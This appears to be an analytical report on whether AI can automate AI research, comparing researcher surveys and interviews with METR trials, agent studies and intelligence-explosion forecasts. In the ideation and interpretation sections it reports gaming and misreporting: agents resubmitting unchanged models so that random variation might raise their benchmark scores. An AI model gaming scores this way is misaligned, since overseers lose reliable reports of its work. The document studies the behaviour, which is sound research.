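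Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, although one never answered the question directly. Anthropic did not ask the other 11 whether they had misread the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could hardly raise the final count. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening lines, that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

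METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. The poll also covered the whole job rather than individual tasks. Anthropic described the missing abilities only in general terms, as broad, coherent and collaborative problem-solving, so it is unclear whether staff thought the model would fail at debugging or at choosing experiments.

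### Gains that people report and gains that METR measured

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, reached many more employers. It included 71 researchers, 87 software engineers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. When the question was worded the same way for three dates, the median respondent reported a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

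Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its own staff and their contacts replied far more often. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey asked how people divided their time between activities, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse those answers, so the published results don't show which research tasks AI helped with most.

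The best reason to doubt such estimates is METR's own randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. A second experiment, which began in August 2025, included 10 of these developers and 47 new ones.

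| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast for the first trial | −38% | – |
| Developers' forecast before the first trial | −24% | – |
| Developers' belief after the first trial | −20% | – |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured later, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured later, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

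In the first trial, the developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed when using AI, but afterward they believed it had made them 1.25 times as fast. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would account for the entire 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

Anthropic replies that its staff may have learnt which tasks to delegate, and that the trial did not account for this skill. It has a point about the setting, since the developers knew their large, mature projects very well, and Anthropic's staff say they tend not to delegate such work. But METR's developers could ignore the AI tools when they expected no help from them, and they still ended up slower. The machine learning experts' predictions were further off than the developers', which suggests that expertise in AI may not correct the error.

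The later results suggest that AI now speeds developers up, although both confidence intervals include zero effect. The results probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR therefore treats the data as very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

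### The predictions of 2024

Owen's eight interviewees were looking five years ahead, to 2029. A prediction that AI would not manage a task by then is already wrong if AI can do the task now, while a prediction that it would has almost three years left to come true. A check made now is therefore much more likely to find predictions that underestimated AI progress than ones that overestimated it.

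| Part of AI research | Common view in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Easier to automate, but probably not soon | Too slow |
| Debugging | Easier, especially with an explicit error message | Holds for visible errors; unclear for silent ones |
| Experiment design | Divided | Unclear, with early evidence for the doubters |
| Ideation | Harder | Holds for open questions; too slow where ideas are cheap to test |
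| Interpretation | Harder | Holds so far |
| Effect on a researcher's speed | From about 5% faster to 2.5 times as fast | Cannot yet be judged |

### Implementation and debugging

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of whole projects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so it could not look up their results. One question was about the personality traits of language models and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables of data can handle. The agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original researchers then graded its paper.

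The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments, managing rented machines and compiling finished papers. During this work, people helped only with logistics, such as supplying passwords and repairing a fault in the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators to predict what would happen, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but neither agent did. Six of Owen's eight interviewees had doubted that agents able to implement well-defined experiments would arrive soon. These studies did not test agents on Owen's sparse-attention task, but the work the agents did looks at least as hard, so those doubts were too pessimistic.

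OpenAI's staff still often help its agents complete tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI also reported that, of the tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours and that its agents completed successfully, over half had involved at least one human intervention.

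This figure covers about six months, so it includes older models, and an AI system did the classifying. OpenAI doesn't say how much each intervention mattered, so the figure may include both a researcher who answers a question about file names and one who rescues a failing project. Even so, it suggests that the intern assists researchers on many half-day tasks instead of fully automating them.

The two findings are compatible partly because Kirgis and colleagues let the agents choose their own experiments, so an agent that couldn't get one to work could switch to another. At OpenAI, researchers usually want a particular thing built, and the agent has to fit it into a large system that other people wrote.

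Debugging has gone much as the interviewees expected. In the project on tables of data, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where its teams help with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Crashes are easy to notice, but there is less evidence on silent errors, the kind one of Owen's interviewees most wanted AI to find. The agent on the tables project did catch a statistical mistake that had briefly made the project's main finding look reversed. But GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks, according to the joint paper of September 2026.

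### Experiment design

On the conference's six-point scale, the original researchers gave one agent's paper a 2 ("reject") and the other's a 1 ("strong reject"). They mainly criticized the choice of data and experiments. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped an idea when such a test found nothing.

A good idea can easily fail a test that is too small. Suppose an idea raises a success rate from 50% to 60%. With 400 trials of each version, a standard significance test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 40 trials of each, the chance would fall to about 15%. An agent that discarded every idea after one such small test would lose most of its good ones. It would also work through its list very quickly, as these agents did. The one studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an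 approach after five.

More resources might not have helped, because both agents left over half of their thinking budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software. This agent used up the full $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial ones, but its experiments were also too small.

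These are only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. That may have affected how they set up and described the test, but it can hardly explain two clear rejections by the people who posed the questions. A bigger limitation is that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, which the company had restricted in AI research. The failures therefore show what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 could not do in mid-2026, and a better model could quickly change the result.

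Owen's participants disagreed about whether turning an idea into an experiment was formulaic enough to automate. The evidence so far favours those who thought it was not, but two projects aren't enough to settle the question with more than two years to go.

### Ideation, with and without a score to raise

One of Owen's interviewees had expected agents to find it hard to raise a model's test score without being told how. Agents can now do very similar work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Chen and Kirchner worked at or through Anthropic, so the paper is partly Anthropic's report on its own model.

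For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. They then shared the result with each other and tried again. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better or worse than agents that started from their own.

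This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas on average. People submitted 30 ideas, or about four per behaviour, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150. If the quality of all ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four only about one, so the agents would win easily without better research taste. The agents also learnt from each attempt, whereas people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

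Why the agents won may not matter to a laboratory if tests are quick and need little compute. For example, 150 half-hour training runs take 75 hours on a single chip. When one test needs thousands of chips for weeks, no laboratory can run 150 of them, and choosing the right experiments beforehand becomes much more valuable. Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with bad behaviour that appears only after an agent has worked for days.

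In an early, larger-scale trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates how well the agent did, because it was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit. It also dealt with only ten known problems, while Anthropic's full training has to do much more.

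People in this study had also done part of the experiment design by picking several benchmarks that together capture a behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

The agents behind the two rejected papers worked without a score. The projects' original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but the agents struggled once those hypotheses failed. The agent on the tables project abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, settled on arguing that no such method could work. In the other project, David Africa, one of the graders, saw the agent's ideas grow narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. AI therefore seems better at coming up with a plausible starting point than Owen's interviewees expected, but their doubts about its ability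 to find a new direction still look right.

Usage figures are weak evidence of who makes the major research decisions. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. But that share would be small even if AI made every major decision, because choosing a direction takes far fewer words than writing the code. Owen's interviewees had earlier described planning as vital but quick.

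### Interpretation

The agents also drew poor conclusions from their results. After a few signals inside a model failed to reveal unusual data, the agent on the tables project concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents were better at criticism than this suggests. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over. This could mean that AI can recognise weak research but can't yet fix it, or that the reviewer would reject any paper. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because both papers were bad.

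Some wrong conclusions are harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The risk is greatest where nobody can reliably check the answer. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score, and an unwary reader would have mistaken the higher score for an improvement.

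Owen's interviewees expected analysis to be among the hardest parts of research to automate. Nothing in the two papers contradicts this prediction, but they are limited evidence that it was right.

### Time saved

The predictions about speed are harder to check, because agents can work for hours without saving their users as many hours. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Some of the agents' output duplicates another agent's work, is wrong or is never used.

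Records of actual work can also overstate how much time AI saves. METR (2026) studied transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated that tasks done with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR considers this a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people choose different tasks when AI makes some of them quick to do.

The later experiment with developers is the closest thing to a measurement. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, with a plausible range of 0.9 to 1.6. That range includes the 1.2 to 1.5 times that one of Owen's more doubtful interviewees thought was the most a copilot could achieve. But the developers were not AI researchers, and the experiment lacked many of the people and tasks most likely to benefit. The interviewee who expected to save 60%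 of their time was imagining an agent that needed no help, and OpenAI's intern still needs some.

Forethought's estimates for a fully automated laboratory are even harder to test, since no such laboratory exists. Its interviewees expected computing power to become the main limit. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

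## Researchers' answers against AI 2027 and its successor model

Researchers' estimates of their own speed have also become inputs to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how a fictional company, OpenBrain, could automate its own research during 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of the year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's calculations with a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), and it has revised its forecast dates three times since.

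In both AI 2027 and its successor model, AI takes over coding first, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researchers, and finally surpasses them. Most researchers in the interview studies expected the same order. They disagree with the modellers mainly about how long AI will be good at coding but not at choosing and interpreting experiments.

### Four milestones

In the scenario's takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland attached a progress multiplier to each stage. They counted only software progress and assumed no growth in computing power for training. They think larger training runs account for about half of current AI progress, so overall AI progress would speed up by about half as much.

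| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's work on AI research, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | July 2027 | 19 years |
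| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the company's median one | 250 | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | April 2028 | – |

AI 2027's dates are much less certain than they look. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence still runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

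### Four years of work in four months

Interviewees most doubted the step from coder to researcher. To estimate how long that step would take, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack.

| What separates the coder from a full researcher | Probability | Time people alone would need |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| New training environments that cost no more to run | 25% | 2 years (1–4) |
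| Training that needs much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data | 30% | About 5 years (2–15) |

If there is a gap at all, they put its median length at four years of human work. The AI systems then shorten it. In their simulation, the multiplier is 5 when the coder arrives and grows exponentially to 25 by the time the researcher does. Its average over the interval is

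(25 − 5) / ln 5 ≈ 12.4.

Four years divided by 12.4 is about 0.32 years, or just under four months. The full simulation, which also allows for the other possible lengths, gave a median of 0.3 years. Four professional forecasters whom the modellers consulted expected it to take 0.55 years.

This result depends on AI's taste improving steadily. If the multiplier stayed at 5 until the researcher arrived, the interval would be almost ten months.

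The multiplier is hardest to justify when a scientific advance is still needed. An automated coder could test any proposal almost immediately, but someone would still have to think of the right one. If faster coding only doubled the speed of that search, five years of human work would take two and a half, and the superhuman researcher would arrive in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this obstacle, which many interviewees described, a 30% probability and assumed that coding would help a great deal in overcoming it.

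### Polls behind the multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the coder's multiplier of 5 from how a company could use its machines differently, not from a poll. Suppose the best team normally gets a fifth of the computing power. Giving it all of the computing power might make it only 1.5 times as fast today, because the machines would be mostly idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast. With smaller experiments, less waste and more elaborate tests, their estimates combined to 5.8, and they settled on 5.

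This fivefold speedup is twice the maximum implied by the most optimistic answer in Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, which was 2.5 times. Both figures could be right, because the participant was describing their existing work, and a company with instant coding would organise its research differently.

The superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25 relies more on what researchers said.

| Change to the company | Factor | Basis |
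|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with no more computing power | 7 | Polls of 185 people on Twitter and 6 AI safety researchers on Slack, adjusted by judgement |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | Modellers' estimate |
| Every worker is as good as the best one | 2.5 | Survey of 8 researchers and engineers |
| Near-identical workers share blind spots | About 0.5 | Modellers' guess |
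| All four changes | 26 | |

The Slack poll's median answer for the first factor was that work would go at 60% of its current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because work at leading companies is more compute-intensive. People who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time, so they extended the 40% figure to that case and got 22% of the thirtyfold speed, or a factor of 7. Their formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), gives 26%, which would raise the factor to nearly 8.

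The survey of eight people has the most influence on the later milestones. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the modellers questioned friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The modellers paraphrase their question as how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. They had expected an answer of 4 times, but the median answer was 6.25. They assumed that going from a company's actual mix of staff to one where everyone matched the best would give half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is √6.25, or 2.5 times.

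For research taste alone, the friends' median answer was 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 3.25² (roughly 10) to get 250. A median answer of 2 would have given 100.

A separate calculation gave a multiplier of 24, close to the earlier 25. It started with the average speedup of 5 from Forethought's five interviews, doubled it to cover software alone, and multiplied it by 2.5 because the AI systems would all match the best researcher. Both calculations use the same 2.5 from the same eight people, so an error in that figure would distort both. The modellers also tried building up the researcher's multiplier from separate gains, as they had for the coder, but rejected the result of 417 because it felt too high.

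### Research taste as value per experiment

The successor model calculates speedups in its simulation instead of using fixed multipliers. Its first milestone, the automated coder, can replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power, and doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as any person. The superhuman AI researcher can replace the other researchers too, and its research taste matches that of the best one. It no longer needs thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers.

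In this model, better taste means a company gets more value from each experiment. The modellers rate an AI's ability by how many standard deviations it is above or below the company's median researcher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reports Lifland's estimate that the top researcher gets 4 times as much value from an experiment as the median one.

The time between the coder and researcher milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the coder arrives, and how quickly that taste then improves. The modellers estimated the speed of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Those measures all have scores, so they are a weak guide to research taste, which interviewees expected to be hard to train partly because it lacks one.

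Better taste also speeds up the research that improves taste. Let m be the number of doublings in taste for each doubling of effective compute, and let β represent how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1).

With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248, so b was about 1.2. If one doubling took a year, the next two would take about 14 and 17 months. With the settings behind *AI 2027*, b was about 0.7, and the next two doublings would take 8 and 6 months.

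However, the new median is close to the point at which the loop would start to accelerate. Taste would have to improve about 27% faster for the same growth in effective compute, and the loop did accelerate in 38% of the simulations. More computing power and better coding also help, so Lifland still gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance within three years.

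By August 2026, the modellers had some direct evidence about research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable research judgements. In response, Lifland raised his setting for how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo already used 3, which is 30% higher than Lifland's new figure. A difference of about that size can determine whether the feedback loop slows down or accelerates, so two people who built the model together can reach different conclusions from it.

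### From a staff survey to a date

The original version of the successor model relied mainly on METR's time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single assumption, about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work could narrow the range considerably.

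In August the AI Futures Project made coding speed its preferred basis for the forecast. In the simplest version, the gain from AI (the speedup minus 1) doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the coders. If U is the speedup now, A the speedup at which the automated coder arrives, and D the doubling time in months, the wait is

D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present speedup (U), 20 for the speedup to be reached (A) and five months for the doubling time (D) of the gain, which is the speedup minus 1. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Replacing only the present speedup changes the date a lot.

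| Present speedup of coding | Basis | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Top of the range Kokotajlo cites from METR's trial with developers | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4× | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Surveys of Anthropic's staff also influenced the doubling time. Reported speedups rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong even for an Anthropic model. He then lengthened it to five months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the pace was slower.

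He recognised that staff probably overestimate the gain, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. That is true if they exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both survey answers by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7. AI would then have been slowing staff down at the start, so the initial gain would be negative and a doubling time could not be calculated.

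The two surveys also covered different people and used different averages. The 1.25 figure was the median for a group selected from the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 was a geometric mean. Both figures concern speed, and METR expects reported speed gains to overstate gains in the value of work.

The modellers also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland also looked at the results of the simple version before choosing his settings for coding speed.

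### Agreement on the order

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take over coding first because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check, which is much the same reason many interviewees gave. The two are less sure of the order than their milestones suggest, since they put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder already being a superhuman researcher.

Tests in 2026 suggest that some kinds of research taste may not lag far behind. P-Zero Research's result concerns judgements that an experiment can verify. Anthropic tested a different kind of judgement with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI-written research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both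 proposals, people agreed with each other 83% of the time.

The two results are consistent if AI first learns taste in areas where experiments provide the answers. However, TASTE can't show that Fable 5's choices were worse, because it compares them with researchers' opinions, which have proved unreliable before, rather than with the results of carrying out the proposals.

### The disputed step to judgement

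Many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 saw coming up with good ideas as a separate obstacle for AI, while in the AI 2027 scenario overcoming it usually takes months. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the modellers also expected that it would take people several years without AI, but they think AI will do most of that work itself.

The disagreement depends on how much a very good coder helps to develop research taste. Such a coder could make it possible to run far more experiments and train AI on the results. This would work if taste comes mainly from seeing many experiments succeed and fail. But if the experiments that matter are large training runs, a company can't run thousands of them, however fast its coders are. And if taste includes choosing goals whose value becomes clear only years later, many quick experiments may not teach it at all.

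The 2026 studies of AI agents give some support to both the researchers and the modellers. Agents did well when they had a score to improve and could test their work quickly, but poorly on open research questions. The modellers' short interval therefore looks most plausible for research that has such a score and quick tests.

### Dates for different events

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The other forecasts are for broader events.

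| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
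| Experts on the LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The researcher milestone compares AI with people who have no AI, so a company could reach it and still do better by keeping some researchers to work alongside the AI. In the essay about the 2025 interviews, the last phase begins only when ending human oversight improves the results, which could happen later than the researcher milestone.

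The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. The survey's definition covers "every task", including plumbing and surgery, so AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still not meet that definition until 2042. The LEAP definition is harder to reconcile with the modellers' forecast because it excludes jobs that are mainly physical. If both dates were right, AI would match the best AI researchers more than 20 years before it matched strong professionals in all other desk jobs, a far longer delay than the modellers expect.

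The most closely related forecast comes from METR's pilot study, where the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. That acceleration would almost certainly occur if a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027 and made software progress anything like 25 times as fast. The modellers now think such a researcher is likely, so they disagree with both groups about the next two years as well as the distant future.

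### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The modellers' own dates have changed several times.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

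The April 2026 figures are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Seven months later, Kokotajlo expected the researcher to arrive before the date he had given in April for the coder.

The delay in the December forecast came mostly from changes to the calculations. With Lifland's settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the version of the old model used for comparison. About two of those years came from predicting that AI would help less before it fully automated coding, partly because the old model had not properly allowed for diminishing returns and contained a bug. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. New estimates for other settings added the remaining year.

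The November change had a different cause. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. This would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

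By the same arithmetic, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 times for AI's part. A speedup of 1.7 also doesn't show which tasks AI has taken over, because faster coding alone could produce it if people spent at least 41% of their working time on coding before AI. The evidence strongly supports an earlier date for the automated coder, but it supports an earlier date for the automated researcher only if AI acquires research taste soon after it automates coding.

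### Who has studied the question

The AI Futures Project doesn't defer to surveys, mainly because most experts seem to have thought little about forecasting AGI. It points out that answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey depended heavily on the wording, which would be unlikely if respondents had settled views. Kokotajlo also argues that AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years. His argument fits the record of forecasting panels, which have repeatedly underestimated progress on benchmarks.

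Critics have good answers to both points. The modellers have studied the question, but their forecasts have not been stable, and METR objects that their model can produce dates two decades apart, depending on assumptions nobody can check. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called the scenario's narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". METR's criticism is more useful because it identifies the assumption that causes the problem. The past underestimates mostly concern test scores, so a panelist who expected too little progress in mathematics or coding could still be right that these skills will not turn into research taste within months.

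The modellers also rely on the opinions of researchers, including eight friends, five Forethought interviewees and Anthropic's staff. They can reasonably trust some of these answers more than a survey's dates, since comparing colleagues is easier than predicting the year AI will replace them. But the friends' answers are about the value of good taste to a company. They don't show how soon AI will acquire it, which is the assumption that interviewees dispute.

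## Researchers' answers against economic models of research feedback

Economists model the same feedback loop without milestones. They treat research as a form of production that turns labour and computing power into better algorithms. The outcome depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, and on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Interviewers have asked researchers a good deal about labour and computing power, but very little about how fast ideas get harder to find.

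Tom Davidson of Forethought has worked on several of these models. His 2023 compute-centric model covers all the inputs to AI progress, including hardware research and spending on chips, and allows for partial automation, as a later Forethought paper notes. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, modeled a narrower case where AI does every research task and the hardware stays fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, kept human researchers in the model and tried to estimate how strong the research feedback loop is now. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors work at universities.

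### How well labour replaces computing power

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour, K the computing power for experiments and Y the speed of progress in AI software, all equal to 1 today. Then

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The weight on computing power is α, and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, labour can replace computing power completely. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), so more labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. If ρ is below 0, progress needs both inputs, and with K fixed at 1, no amount of labour can raise the speed above α^(1/ρ). The elasticity of substitution, which METR used to compare coding with other work,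 equals 1/(1 − ρ).

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson set α at one half and calculated this ceiling for several values of ρ. The last column below applies the same formula to Forethought's interview scenario, in which AI copies give a company 900 times the labour.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2× | 2.0× |
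| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4× | 3.7× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7× | 4.8× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 10× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024× | 17× |
| 0 | 1 | None | 30× |

Estimates of the substitution parameter from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI argued that limited computing power would soon stop a software-only loop, using a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than six.

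Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

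### What 900 times the labour implies

Forethought's five researchers thought the copies would make AI progress roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. If speed rises with labour to some fixed power x, then 900^x equals the speedup, and

x = ln(speedup) / ln 900.

A speedup of 2 gives ln 2/ln 900, or about 0.10, so each doubling of labour would make progress 7% faster. A speedup of 5, the geometric mean of the answers, gives 0.24, and each doubling would make progress 18% faster. A speedup of 20 gives ln 20/ln 900, or about 0.44, and each doubling would make progress 36% faster.

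Company budgets offer a rough check on the researchers' answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If a company divides its money well, the last dollar spent on people brings the same gain as the last dollar spent on chips, and the exponent for a small change in labour equals labour's share of spending. The exponent would then be about 0.33, which is within the researchers' range.

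The same conversion works for answers about computing power.

| Who answered | Supposed change | Speed of research | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's five researchers | 900 times the labour | 2–20× | 0.10–0.44 |
| Sholto Douglas, on the Gemini programme | 10 times the computing power | 5× | 0.70 |
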